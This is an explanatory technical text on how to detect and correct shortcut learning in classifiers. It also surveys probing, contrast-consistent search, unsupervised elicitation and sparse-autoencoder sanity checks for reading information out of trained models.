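Worst-group accuracy, which is a model's accuracy on the group where it does worst, exposes such a failure. Researchers usually form the groups by combining the right answer with the suspected shortcut. For example, two kinds of bird and two backgrounds make four groups. The background model scores 100% on two of them and 0% on the other two, so its worst-group accuracy is 0%.

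The standard benchmark of this kind is Waterbirds, whose creators pasted birds from one collection of photographs onto landscapes from another. In the 4,795 training images, 95% of each kind of bird has its usual background, which leaves about 240 exceptions. In the test images, the background is no guide to the kind of bird. Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification*, quote earlier results in which an ordinary network averaged 97.3% but scored only 63.3% on its worst group. (Averages on this benchmark usually weight each group by its share of the training data.)

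A drop in worst-group accuracy can also go unnoticed, because average accuracy may not fall with it. In *The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness*, Dharmasiri, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers on small random subsets of Waterbirds. As the subsets shrank, worst-group accuracy fell substantially while average accuracy stayed high.

Worst-group accuracy is easy to compute once the groups are labeled, but someone has to suspect the shortcut first. It is also noisy, because the worst group is often the smallest. If a model's true accuracy on a group is 70%, its measured accuracy on 50 images can easily be anywhere from 57% to 83%. Taking the lowest of several noisy measurements also tends to underestimate the true worst-group accuracy.

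### New hospitals and later years

Testing on data from another place or period can reveal a shortcut that nobody has thought of. In the best-known early case, from 2018, John Zech and colleagues studied networks that detect pneumonia in chest X-rays. Delzer and Bender (2026) recount in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* that such a network relied on markings that differed between hospitals, and that pneumonia was more common at some hospitals than others.

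Delzer and Bender created a similar problem with microscope images of tissue from two hospitals. One hospital's images are pinker and the other's are more purple. They selected the images so that 98% of the healthy tissue came from one hospital and 98% of the cancerous tissue came from the other. A network trained on these images got 99% of the validation images right, because the validation images had the same mix. On test images with equal numbers of healthy and cancerous samples from each hospital, it scored 55.3% overall and 9.2% on the worst group.

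Data from new sites are expensive to collect, and a lower score there can have many causes, such as different patients, a different machine or a shortcut that no longer works. A good score isn't conclusive either, because if a third hospital also stained most of its cancerous tissue purple, the network could still score well by relying on the color.

### When familiar accuracy predicts accuracy elsewhere

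On many benchmarks that test models in new settings, the models that do best on familiar data also do best on the new data, a pattern called "accuracy on the line". Where it holds, developers can choose the model that scores highest on familiar data. But it doesn't always hold. For example, Sarridis and colleagues' two models had nearly equal ImageNet accuracy but differed greatly in accuracy on the worst-performing group in UrbanCars.

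Two imaginary bird classifiers differ in whether they use the background. Model A ignores it and is right 90% of the time, whatever the background. Model B relies on it, and is right 99% of the time when a bird appears against its usual background but only 40% of the time when it doesn't.

| Share of birds on their usual background | Accuracy of A | Accuracy of B |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 90% | 96% |
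| 90% | 90% | 93% |
| 80% | 90% | 87% |
| 50% | 90% | 70% |

B scores higher whenever more than about 85% of the birds are on their usual background. If a benchmark's new photographs come from a different camera but 90% of the birds are still on their usual background, B scores higher on them, as it did on the familiar photographs, even though it uses the shortcut.

Olawale Salaudeen and colleagues made this argument against popular benchmarks in 2025. They argue that if models with higher accuracy on familiar data are also reliably more accurate in the new setting, the benchmark lacks the kind of change that makes a shortcut harmful, so it can't test whether models avoid shortcuts. This may help explain why some independent comparisons, mentioned by Delzer and Bender, have found that ordinary training matches or beats methods designed to remove shortcuts.

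Such benchmarks can still measure how well a model performs on images from a new camera. Before using one to test for shortcuts, a researcher could train a model on the shortcut alone, for example on backgrounds with the birds removed, and check that it does badly on the benchmark.

### Changing one thing in the input

Real photographs of waterbirds on land may differ from those of waterbirds on water in other ways, such as the birds' posture or the distance from the camera. Editing a photograph lets us change the background and keep the bird the same. If we move a duck from a lake to a lawn and the model's probability for "waterbird" falls from 0.95 to 0.40, the new background is the likely cause. Clumsy editing might also cause the drop, so we should paste the same duck onto a different lake as a control.

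A counterfactual explainer searches for a small, realistic change to an image that changes the model's answer. Delzer and Bender trained a network to recognise smiles, using portraits with a watermark that was usually bolder on smiling faces, and then applied an explainer to it. For one unsmiling face, the explainer changed the answer to "smiling" by altering the mouth. For another, it made the watermark bolder and left the mouth unchanged, which suggests that the network had learned the watermark as a shortcut.

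The change has to be realistic because faint noise that looks meaningless to a person can also flip a network's answer. But it can be hard to tell whether an edit is realistic. Delzer and Bender, for example, could not tell whether anything was wrong with the edited tissue images they examined.

### Searching for shortcuts that nobody suspected

*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) automates the whole search for shortcuts in text classifiers. A language model reads unlabelled training examples and proposes superficial patterns, each written as a line of code that is true or false for any text. The program keeps the patterns that correlate with a label in two separate parts of the data. To test whether the classifier uses a pattern, GPT-4o rewrites examples to remove it without changing the right answer, and a different language model checks the rewrites. The pattern counts as a shortcut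 if the classifier's probability for the associated label falls by more than three percentage points on average and the drop is statistically significant.

Ravuru and Srivastava applied this to a task in which a classifier decides whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. They found ten patterns in the data, including known ones such as negation in the second sentence. BERT, an older language model, relied on nine of them, and its successor RoBERTa on six. Neither relied on the pattern in which the first sentence contains "always" or "every" and the second contains "never" or "no", even though it raised the odds of "contradiction" tenfold. A strong correlation in the data doesn't prove that a model relies on it.

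The method also misses some shortcuts. In a collection of online comments labelled for toxicity, mentions of certain groups of people act as a shortcut. The search found six of the eight groups that the dataset's creators had labelled, but missed "male" and "female". It also can't find shortcuts such as topic or writing style if no simple true-or-false rule captures them. The researchers audited 100 of the edits and found that six had changed the right answer. When several patterns occurred in the same text, the program usually removed them together, so the measured effect of any one pattern may be too large.

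*Uncovering Shortcut Learning in Audio Classifiers by Discovering Recurring Concepts* (Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes, 2026) describes a method for detecting shortcuts in audio classifiers. The method silences parts of a recording to find which moments affect the classifier's answer, then uses six audio-language models to describe those moments. A language model identifies recurring descriptions and keeps those shared by at least three of the six models.

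To test the detector, the researchers trained classifiers on recordings in which one sound always came with another, such as applause with laughter. The table shows each classifier's balanced score for the target sound on recordings with and without the accompanying sound.

| Target sound | Accompanying sound in training | Score with it | Score without it | Detector's description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
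| Applause | Laughter | 94.3% | 86.8% | "Laughter" |
| Car | Male speech | 89.7% | 76.7% | "Male Speech" |
| Liquid | Female speech | 84.7% | 57.9% | "Speaking" |
| Bird | Wind | 88.9% | 71.3% | "Continuous Sound" |
| Dog | Clock | 79.1% | 79.7% | Nothing about a clock |

The first four classifiers had each learned a shortcut, and the detector clearly identified three of these shortcuts. For wind, it produced only a vague description that someone would have to investigate by listening. Only one of the six audio models recognised the wind, so the voting rule discarded the right answer. The dog classifier had not learned to use the clock, and the detector raised no false alarm about it.

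These results are encouraging, but the test was small. The detector also described some applause as an "Explosion" and a dog as "Sneezing", so a person still has to decide which descriptions point to a shortcut.

### Four ways to retrain a model

Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all examples. At the usual 95% share, this favours model B, which gets 4% of the photographs wrong, over model A, which gets 10% wrong. Repair methods change either the objective or the examples.

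**Group distributionally robust optimization** (group DRO) minimises the loss of whichever group does worst:

minimise the largest R_g over all groups g

where R_g is the average loss in group g. If we count errors as the loss, A's worst group has a loss of 10% and B's has 60%, so group DRO prefers A. In practice the algorithm gives each group a weight, raises the weights of groups with high losses as it goes along, and trains on the weighted total.

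Group distributionally robust optimisation needs a group label for every training and validation example. It can also fail if the network memorises the training images where the shortcut fails, because the training loss is then close to zero in every group even though the network still uses the shortcut on new images. Shiori Sagawa and colleagues, who developed the standard version, therefore used strong weight decay and stopped training early. They also added a term proportional to 1/√n to the loss of a group with n examples. With groups of 392 and 8 images, this term is seven times larger for the small group.

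**Just Train Twice** does not need group labels for the training data. It trains a first model briefly, collects the set E of training examples that this model gets wrong, and trains a second model with extra weight on them:

minimise (sum of losses outside E) + λ × (sum of losses in E)

The method relies on the first model's errors being mostly exceptions to the shortcut. Garg and colleagues give a formula for the share of exceptions among the errors. If a fraction ρ of the examples fit the shortcut, and the first model departs from the shortcut with probability ε, this share is

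(1 − ε)(1 − ρ) / [ερ + (1 − ε)(1 − ρ)]

For our 1,000 photographs, ρ is 0.95, so 50 are exceptions. If the first model departs from the background 2% of the time (ε = 0.02), it gets 49 of the exceptions and 19 of the other 950 photographs wrong, so 72% of its errors are exceptions. If each error then counts 20 times in retraining, the exceptions' share of the total weight rises from 5% to 43%. But if the first model departs from the background 20% of the time, only 40 of its 230 errors (17%) are exceptions.

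Just Train Twice is also no use when the first model makes hardly any errors. Ravuru and Srivastava left it out of their toxicity experiments because BERT misclassified only about 3% of the comments. The method needs group labels for the validation data, because developers use those labels to choose settings such as λ and the length of the first round.

**Last-layer retraining**, also called deep feature reweighting, keeps everything in the network except its last layer. It fits a new last layer to a small set with equally many examples from each group:

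minimise the average loss on the balanced set, changing only the last layer

This is fast and needs group labels only for the small set, which should preferably contain images the network has not trained on. It works only if the network has already learned the true feature, as Tsoy and Konstantinov's image networks largely had but the network in LaBonte and Muthukumar's theorem had not.

**Invariant risk minimization** needs to know which environment each example came from, such as the country or hospital, but not which feature is the shortcut. It looks for a rule that suits every environment as it stands:

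minimise the sum over environments e of [Rₑ + λ × (slope of Rₑ)²]

Here Rₑ is the average loss in environment e. The slope measures how that loss would change if we made all of the model's scores slightly larger, which would make its answers more confident. The slope is zero if the current level of confidence is best for that environment.

Suppose that using grass to identify cows gives the right answer 80% of the time in one country and 90% in another, with equally many photographs from each. A model that relies on grass and is trained on photographs from both countries gives its answers a probability of 85%. That is too confident for the first country, where the best scores would be 20% smaller, and not confident enough for the second, where they would be 27% larger, so the penalty is above zero. A model that recognises the animal's shape and is right 90% of the time in both countries can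 use a probability of 90% in both, so its penalty is zero.

If the grass rule were right 85% of the time in both countries, its penalty would also be zero. The method depends on the shortcut's strength varying between environments, much as some identifiability proofs require environments that differ enough.

### What the methods achieve on standard benchmarks

Garg and colleagues list results, mostly from earlier papers, for three of these methods on Waterbirds and CelebA. The CelebA task is to recognise blond hair, and the smallest group is blond men, who make up 0.85% of the training images.

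| Method | Group labels needed | Waterbirds, worst group | Waterbirds, average | CelebA, worst group | CelebA, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | None | 63.3% | 97.3% | 40.3% | 95.7% |
| Just Train Twice | Validation | 86.7% | 93.3% | 81.1% | 88.0% |
| Last-layer retraining | Validation | 92.1% | 96.7% | 86.9% | 91.1% |
| Group DRO | Training and validation | 90.7% | 92.7% | 89.3% | 92.8% |

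All three methods greatly improve accuracy on the worst group but lower average accuracy somewhat. On 1,000 photographs with the same mix of backgrounds as the training data, a model trained with group DRO would make about 73 errors, and one trained the ordinary way about 27. If that mix is certain to continue and every error matters equally, the ordinary model is the better choice.

Small differences between the methods mean little, because the reported baseline accuracy of ordinary training varies between papers. *Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage* (Octadion, Yudistira and Nakashima, 2026) quotes a published worst-group accuracy of 72.6% for ordinary training on Waterbirds, nine points higher than the figure in the table.

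### A comparison with very few exceptions

Waterbirds has about 240 exceptions in its training data. Delzer and Bender asked how repair methods perform with far fewer, as might happen with a rare disease. They ran nine tests on five image datasets, four of which had two versions. In eight of the tests, each small group had only eight training images and two validation images.

They compared last-layer retraining and group DRO with three methods that use explanations of the model's behaviour:

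- P-ClArC estimates which direction in the network's activations corresponds to the shortcut, and removes that component.
- RR-ClArC estimates the same direction, then trains the network further with a penalty for being sensitive to it.
- Counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD) edits each image until the model changes its answer. If an expert judges that the true class has not changed, the edited image joins the training data with its original label.

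The table gives the average over the nine tests when the methods had correct group labels. CFKD doesn't use such labels.

| Method | Average of the four groups | Worst group |
|---|---|---|
| No repair | 64.7% | 22.3% |
| Last-layer retraining | 68.8% | 35.8% |
| Group DRO | 71.3% | 48.4% |
| P-ClArC | 75.2% | 47.9% |
| RR-ClArC | 78.9% | 60.5% |
| CFKD | 84.1% | 63.4% |

CFKD had the best group average in six of the nine tests. But Bender helped to invent it, and the design of the tests favours it. A second network, trained on data without the shortcut, took the expert's place, which gave CFKD indirect access to many more exceptions than the other methods had. A human expert could provide the same information, but would have to judge about 4,000 edited images for a dataset of 1,000.

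Last-layer retraining had to reuse images from the original training set. In most tests the network already classified all 32 correctly, so the loss was close to zero and retraining changed almost nothing. In the ninth test, on images of ovarian follicles, retraining used 93 images per group and raised the group average from 72.5% to 82.7%, nearly as high as CFKD's. Group DRO started from a network that was already trained and biased, although developers normally use it from the beginning of training.

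CFKD also failed once, on one version of the tissue images, where it left the group average unchanged and lowered worst-group accuracy from 42.1% to 36.2%. Delzer and Bender could not find out why.

Every method that chose its settings by accuracy on the groups had too few validation images to do so reliably. A model that guesses on two exceptions gets both right one time in four, so a search through many settings can easily select a useless model with a perfect score. This particularly affected the ClArC methods, which have many settings to adjust. When there are only eight exceptions for training and two for validation, finding more exceptions may help more than improving the algorithm.

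### Finding the groups without labels

Most of these methods need group labels, which real datasets rarely have. Delzer and Bender tried to get them with Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy). This tool makes a heat map for each image showing which parts influenced the model, then clusters the maps. Images in which the model used the watermark should fall in the same cluster.

SpRAy worked well only on artificial images of squares where the shortcut was background brightness. In four of the nine tests it produced no usable labels. In the worst of the others, only 20% of the images it assigned to one small group belonged there. On the tissue images it picked out a black bar that appeared in a few pictures, and on CelebA it often grouped portraits by background colour instead of gender. Either feature could also be a shortcut, but the researchers had no labels to check this. Automatic clustering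 almost never worked, so they usually had to outline the clusters by hand on t-SNE and UMAP maps, which carries the risks of reading such maps by eye.

Garg and colleagues use the model's errors instead. Their network learns the classes, then splits each class into an "easy" branch for the training examples it got right and a "hard" branch for those it got wrong. It then trains a separate output for each branch and can repeat the split. The hard branches contained 82% of the landbirds on water and 73% of the blond men. The method uses no group labels, and its worst-group accuracy was 88.0% on Waterbirds and 86.1% on CelebA, close to the methods in the table above.

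This method works only if the exceptions are harder to learn. In one set of skin images, coloured patches appear mostly beside harmless lesions, and the hard branch captured only 47% of the harmless lesions without a patch. On handwritten digits where the digit 8 was rare, the method's worst-group accuracy was 93.7%, no better than the 93.9% from ordinary training.

*ProME* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) divides the training data into two artificial environments for a version of invariant risk minimization. It scores each example by how much more similar the network's current representation of it is to the average for its own class than to the average for the other class, then splits the examples at the median score. Among methods with the same access to group labels, this raised the average worst-group accuracy across benchmarks from 83.9% to 87.0%. The method does not need group labels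 for the training data, but it still uses labelled validation data to refit the last layer and choose the final model.

Ravuru and Srivastava use the patterns their detector finds to retrain the model. Each pattern has a line of code that automatically sorts every comment into a group. Last-layer retraining with these groups raised BERT's worst-group accuracy on the toxicity data from 59.0% to 71.8%. An earlier paper had reported 70.1% with groups labelled by hand. The two results are only roughly comparable, but the automatic groups were evidently good enough to be useful.

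Choosing training examples that weaken the correlation is less dependable. Dharmasiri and colleagues tested many ways of selecting subsets of ten datasets and found that subsets with a weaker correlation did not reliably produce more robust models.

### Prediction sets that miss the worst group

Some systems return a set of possible answers instead of one. In conformal prediction, developers take labelled calibration examples and use the model to score how poorly the correct label fits each one. They then find the threshold below which 90% of these scores fall. For a new example, the set contains every label that scores below the threshold. If new examples resemble the calibration examples, about 90% of the sets will contain the correct label.

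That guarantee applies to the average over all images. Octadion and colleagues tested one ordinary model on Waterbirds and found that the sets contained the right answer for 89% of all test images, but for only 51% of waterbirds on land. This group made up 2.5% of the calibration data, so its failures had almost no effect on the threshold. A threshold that covers 91% of the other images and 51% of this group still covers 90% overall.

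The shortfall follows an exact formula:

target − coverage of worst group = (1 − π) × (coverage of the rest − coverage of worst group)

where π is the worst group's share of the calibration data. The smaller the group, the more of the gap between it and the rest it has to bear as a shortfall.

Using a separate threshold for each group raised coverage of the worst group from 51% to 85%, without retraining the model. Across the training methods that Octadion and colleagues compared, worst-group coverage differed by up to 36 percentage points with one threshold, but by at most 2.4 points with separate ones. In the same setting, last-layer retraining also brought worst-group coverage to 85%, with a single threshold.

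Separate thresholds achieve this partly by making the sets larger. The average set for the worst group grew from 1.08 labels to 1.28. Since there are only two possible labels, at least 28% of these sets contained both. Such a set always includes the correct label but doesn't help the user choose between the two, so coverage can rise without the model becoming more accurate.

Applying the right threshold also requires the background of each new image, which a small model can predict from the image features. With the two main scoring rules, using predicted backgrounds instead of true ones changed worst-group coverage by at most two percentage points in 30 of 34 cases. The experiments changed only how common each group was, so they don't show what happens if the images within a group also change.

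### Choosing a method

**If the shortcut is known**, the choice of method depends mostly on the number of exceptions. Some must be set aside for testing. Estimating a group's accuracy to within about five percentage points takes up to 400 examples, while 50 examples give a margin of up to 14 points. If at least a hundred or so remain for each group, last-layer retraining is a sensible first attempt because it is quick and has few settings. If it hardly helps, the network may not have learned the true feature, and group DRO is an alternative because it can also change the earlier layers. With only a handful of exceptions, it is better to collect more or create them by editing. With none, neither last-layer retraining nor group DRO can work, because both need examples from every group.

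If someone only suspects a shortcut, the first step is to check whether the model uses it. The quickest test is usually to edit only the suspected feature, such as the background, in existing inputs. Measuring worst-group accuracy takes longer because it requires enough exceptions to the shortcut. If 5% of examples are exceptions, finding 400 takes a random sample of about 8,000. A simple classifier for the suspected feature can pick out likely exceptions for a person to confirm. The test examples should not be chosen from the model's own errors, since that would make its accuracy look worse than it is. If the model does use the shortcut, and the training data has known environments but unknown groups, invariant risk minimization is an option, provided that the shortcut's strength differs between environments.

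**If the shortcut is unknown**, developers can look for common features among the errors of a briefly trained model, run an automatic detector, or test on data from a new site or period. Each of these can suggest a shortcut, which developers can then confirm by editing. Just Train Twice or the method of Garg and colleagues may improve the model, but developers can't measure by how much without labelled groups. A detector that finds nothing is only slightly reassuring, since the text detector missed "male" and "female" even though the dataset's creators had labelled both groups.

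## Reading hidden information out of a trained model

The tests described so far examine a model's answers. Researchers can also examine its activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing an input, hoping to find information that the model has learned but that doesn't appear in its answers. As with any other data, the methods used to search activations can report structure that isn't there or pick up a cue that merely correlates with what researchers are looking for.

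### Probes

A probe is a small model that predicts some property from a network's activations. To find out whether a language model represents parts of speech, for example, a researcher runs sentences through it, records the activations for each word, and trains a probe to predict the word's part of speech from them. The language model doesn't change. If the probe does well on new sentences, the activations contain information about parts of speech.

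A network may not use the information that a probe finds in it. Suppose a network receives a person's age and height, its first layer copies both numbers, and its output is twice the age. A probe on the first layer can predict height perfectly, but changing the stored height would not affect the output. Real networks also contain unused information, which is why retraining only the last layer can stop a network from relying on a shortcut. To show that a network uses information, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the output changes.

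A probe can also score well by learning the task itself, even if the language model hasn't learned it. Hewitt and Liang point out in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019) that if the activations preserve everything in the input, a powerful enough probe with enough training data can learn any task from them. They proposed control tasks, a kind of null data for probes. They gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag from the 45 parts of speech used in the real task, and the word kept that tag everywhere it occurred, so "dog" might always count as an adverb. The language model can't have learned these tags, so the probe has to memorise them word by word. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

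The table shows their results for the first layer of ELMo, an early language model.

| Probe | Real parts of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes are equally accurate on the real task, but the largest can memorise almost any assignment of tags, so its success is the weakest evidence about ELMo. Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also change which one comes out ahead. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the word is easier to identify from the first layer, which helps a probe to memorise.

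*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises control tasks as relatively trivial and best solved by pure memorisation, because they give each word one tag, whereas a real word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that success on random tags can come only from the probe. Its own probing method was the least selective of those it compared, although its other tests suggested the opposite. Both objections are fair, and the difference between ELMo's layers supports the second. High selectivity is still reassuring, but low selectivity is inconclusive, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* also concludes.

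Another useful baseline is a classifier trained on the text instead of the activations. *Structured but Silent* (2026) trained probes to predict three aspects of what a user's request requires. On ordinary requests, a probe on the model Llama 3.1 8B got all three right 94.0% of the time, compared with 83.3% for a classifier that only counted the words in the request. On 220 requests with misleading wording, the probe's accuracy fell to 60.5% and the word counter's to 38.6%. Much, but not all, of the probe's accuracy on ordinary requests therefore depended on surface cues. The model itself, prompted with four examples, got only 68.0% of the ordinary requests right, so the probe could extract information that the model's own answers did not reflect.

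### Looking for truth without labels

A probe needs labelled examples, which makes it hard to use one to find out whether a language model "believes" a statement that people can't check. Asking the model may not work either, because a model trained to imitate people may repeat their misconceptions.

In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) proposed contrast-consistent search (CCS), which replaces labels with the logical constraint that a statement and its negation can't both be true.

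The method first turns each question into a contrast pair of texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No", and records the model's activations for each text. The most obvious difference between the two texts is the last word. To remove its effect, the next step, normalisation, subtracts the average of all the "Yes" activations from each "Yes" activation, and does the same for "No".

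Suppose that a text's value along one direction in the activations goes up by 10 if the text ends in "Yes", up by 1 if it is true and down by 1 if it is false. For the first cat question, where "Yes" is correct, the "Yes" text has the value 11 and the "No" text has −1. For "Are cats birds?", the values are 9 and 1. The average is 10 for the "Yes" texts and 0 for the "No" texts. Normalisation subtracts these averages, which leaves 1 and −1 for the first question and −1 and 1 for the second, so the values now depend only on whether the text is true. But if the right answer to every question were "Yes", the averages would be 11 and −1, and normalisation would remove the difference between true and false as well.

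CCS then trains a linear probe that turns each normalised activation into a probability p that the text is true. The loss for each question has two terms:

consistency = [p(yes) − (1 − p(no))]²

confidence = [the smaller of p(yes) and p(no)]²

If p(yes) is 0.9 and p(no) is 0.2, the consistency term is 0.01 and the confidence term is 0.04. A probe could get a loss of zero by answering 0.5 to everything if there were no confidence term, or by calling every text false if there were no consistency term. The final prediction for a question is the average of p(yes) and 1 − p(no). The loss doesn't determine which of the two resulting groups of questions has the answer "yes", so Burns and colleagues reported whichever assignment was more accurate. They also describe a way to make this choice without labels in principle.

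CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy across ten datasets and five models. Asking the models directly and correcting for their bias towards particular answers gave 67.2%, and a probe trained with labels reached 83.7%. Burns and colleagues also ran a test closer to the method's purpose, in which they put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt. The accuracy of UnifiedQA's direct answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while that of CCS rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. The misleading prompt generally had little effect on the other models, so this result comes from only one model.

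### Why any feature will do

The argument for CCS assumes that few features other than truth satisfy its loss. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that every yes-or-no feature of the questions does. Let h be such a feature, equal to 1 for some questions and 0 for the rest. It might record whether the question contains the letter k. Now take a probe with p(yes) = h and p(no) = 1 − h. Then

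consistency = [h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = 0

confidence = [the smaller of h and 1 − h]² = 0

prediction = ½[h + 1 − (1 − h)] = h

Neither term can be negative, so this is the lowest possible loss, even though the probe sorts the questions by the letter k. Minimizing the loss therefore does not guarantee that a probe tracks truth.

The proof shows that such a probe exists as a function, but not that a linear probe can compute that function from a real model's activations, or that training would find it. That depends on which features stand out in the activations, so Farquhar and colleagues tested it.

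In their first experiment, the researchers gave the model Chinchilla film reviews, and the task was to tell positive ones from negative ones. They added "Banana" to the end of half the prompts, chosen at random, and "Shed" to the rest. They then applied CCS and two simpler methods to the activations: PCA on the difference between the two activations in each pair, and k-means with two clusters. All three methods did well without the added words, but with them, accuracy on sentiment fell to 50%, which is chance. PCA and k-means sorted the reviews by the added word instead. CCS did the same in many of its 50 runs, with 100% accuracy in some.

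This is odder than it looks because both texts in a pair end with the same added word, so a simple trace of "Banana" in the activations would cancel out. The methods can find the word only if it changes how the model represents "positive" and "negative". A commenter on the researchers' post, *Discussion*, was surprised that CCS would learn such a combination.

The second experiment used a more natural distractor. The prompt said that Alice was an expert whose answers everyone copied, then gave her opinion of the review, randomly chosen to be positive or negative. The unsupervised methods found her opinion instead of the review's sentiment. Farquhar and colleagues warn that the probe may have detected only whether the word giving Alice's opinion matched the last word of the text, rather than a belief. A probe trained with labels still worked well, so the information about sentiment had not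 been lost.

In a third experiment, Alice's opinion was only implied. In the prompt's examples, she named the topic of each text correctly unless it was a company. She got those wrong because she disliked capitalism. On new texts about companies, almost half of the CCS runs, which differed only in their random starting values, gave Alice's wrong answer. PCA and k-means mostly gave the correct answer.

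The methods did not always fail. PCA and k-means also worked despite "Banana" and "Shed" when the task was to identify topics, and distractors had less effect on a model trained to follow instructions. Alice's opinion had to be repeated several times to get a similarly clear result with that model. Even without a planted distractor, though, results depended on the wording of the prompt. On questions about common misconceptions, telling the model to interpret each question literally improved accuracy, although this should not change the knowledge stored in the model.

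CCS and PCA also agreed more often than their accuracies would predict if they were independent. PCA does not use the logical relation between "yes" and "no", so CCS's performance seems to come mostly from the contrast pairs and rather little from its loss.

### The best reply, and what followed

Collin Burns argued in 2022 that a model may contain several truth-like features, such as its own view and the views of people it can imitate, but that there should be few of them. Researchers could then list them all and work out which one represents the model's knowledge.

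Farquhar and colleagues doubt that the list would be short. Representing what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe helps a model predict text from the internet, and each of these sets of beliefs is about as consistent as the truth. Nobody on either side has counted how many entries the list would have. Even if it were short, someone would need other evidence to choose from it, and that evidence is hardest to get for questions that people can't answer themselves. In *Discussion* (2023), Farquhar and colleagues put the chance that CCS won't directly help to make AI systems safe at over 95%, and the chance that the wider family of consistency methods won't at 70%.

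The strongest practical reply came in 2025 from a team that included Burns. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, described internal coherence maximization (ICM), which works with a model's predictions instead of its activations. It searches for a set of true-or-false labels with a high score:

score = α × (mutual predictability) − (number of contradictions)

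Mutual predictability is the sum of the log-probabilities that the model assigns to each label, given all the other examples and their labels. It is high if the labels follow a single concept that the model recognises. The second term counts contradictions, such as two different answers to the same arithmetic problem both being labelled true. The search typically starts from eight examples with random labels, then adds or revises one label at a time. It always keeps a change that raises the score and occasionally keeps one that doesn't.

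Models trained on these labels judged mathematical solutions and spotted common misconceptions as well as models trained on correct labels. The method guessed an author's gender from a blog post with about 80% accuracy, compared with 60% for human judges. An assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet and trained with the method scored about as well on average as one trained with human labels.

Wen and colleagues then designed a task that should be impossible, in which a poem counted as better if it mentioned the sun, but the model wasn't told this. The method did no better than guessing, because it finds concepts that are already prominent in the model. Farquhar and colleagues gave much the same explanation for CCS. Success therefore depends on truth being the most prominent concept in the data.

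*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested CCS, PCA, a method related to ICM that takes less compute, and several others on Llama 3.1 models. When a character in the prompt agreed with a randomly chosen solution to a mathematics problem, most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Extra punctuation lowered accuracy by less than 5 points for most methods. When given statements by politicians, nearly every method sorted them by political leaning, even when the prompt asked about factual accuracy.

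They also varied the mix of training examples. CCS and PCA did much worse when every solution in the training set was correct, as expected from the normalisation example. When every solution was wrong, both methods did at least as well as with a balanced set, and nobody has explained why. On a mixture of mathematics and political opinions, the methods were about as confident about the opinions, which have no correct answer, as about the mathematics.

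Combining methods helped, but not reliably. Canavan and colleagues stress that such failures can go unnoticed. People need these methods most when they have no correct answers to check against, and without those answers they can't tell that a method has sorted by something else.

Some of ICM's success may also have simpler causes. In *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques* (2026), Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues compared it with basic techniques such as prompting with randomly labelled examples. They report that unsupervised training did about as well as training on correct labels with about 2,000 examples but worse with about 30,000, probably because larger training runs teach the model something new instead of drawing out what it already knows. Researchers are still revising CCS, for example in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (2025).

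### Sparse autoencoders

Probes and CCS look for one property at a time. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are meant to find all the features a network represents, without anyone naming them first. They rest on the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has dimensions by giving each feature its own direction and using only a few at once.

An SAE takes the activations x of one layer and rebuilds them as a weighted sum of directions:

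x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z_m d_m

The encoder computes the weights z, called latents, and the decoder contains the directions d. There are typically 16 to 64 times as many latents as numbers in x, and nearly all of them are zero for any one input. The standard loss is

‖x − rebuilt x‖² + λ × (|z₁| + … + |z_m|)

The first term penalizes reconstruction error and the second penalizes total weight. Suppose x is (3, 4) and the decoder has the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The first two directions rebuild x exactly with weights of 3 and 4, for a total of 7. The third rebuilds x exactly on its own with a weight of 5, which gives a lower loss. Newer designs limit the number of active latents more directly. TopK, for example, keeps the k largest latents for each input and sets the rest to zero.

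Researchers then read the texts that activate each latent most strongly and give the latent a name, such as "legal terminology". But the latents are trained to provide a compact reconstruction, so they may not be the features that the network uses.

### A test with known features

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested sparse autoencoders on artificial activations. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and built each data point from about 20 of them. They then trained four leading sparse autoencoder designs, with the number of latents and the number active at once matched to the data.

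When every direction was equally common, three designs explained about 67% of the variance but found almost none of the directions. One of them, BatchTopK, closely matched only 3 of the 3,200. TopK found 99.9%, so the data contained enough information to find them.

In a more realistic version, some directions appeared in about one data point in 16 and others in one in 300,000. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the directions and the other three recovered 7% to 9%, nearly all of them common. The most common 8% of the directions account for about 55% of all appearances, so a design can rebuild the data fairly well and still miss most of the directions that produced it.

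### Replacing learned parts with random ones

In a real language model nobody knows the true features, so researchers judge SAEs by indirect scores. Korznikov and colleagues asked how well an SAE scores if it can't learn properly. They trained SAEs on the language model Gemma-2-2B and restricted some of them in one of three ways:

- The decoder's directions stay fixed at random values.
- The decoder's directions can move, but only within about 37° of their random starting points.
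- The encoder's weights stay fixed at random values, so chance largely determines which inputs activate each latent.

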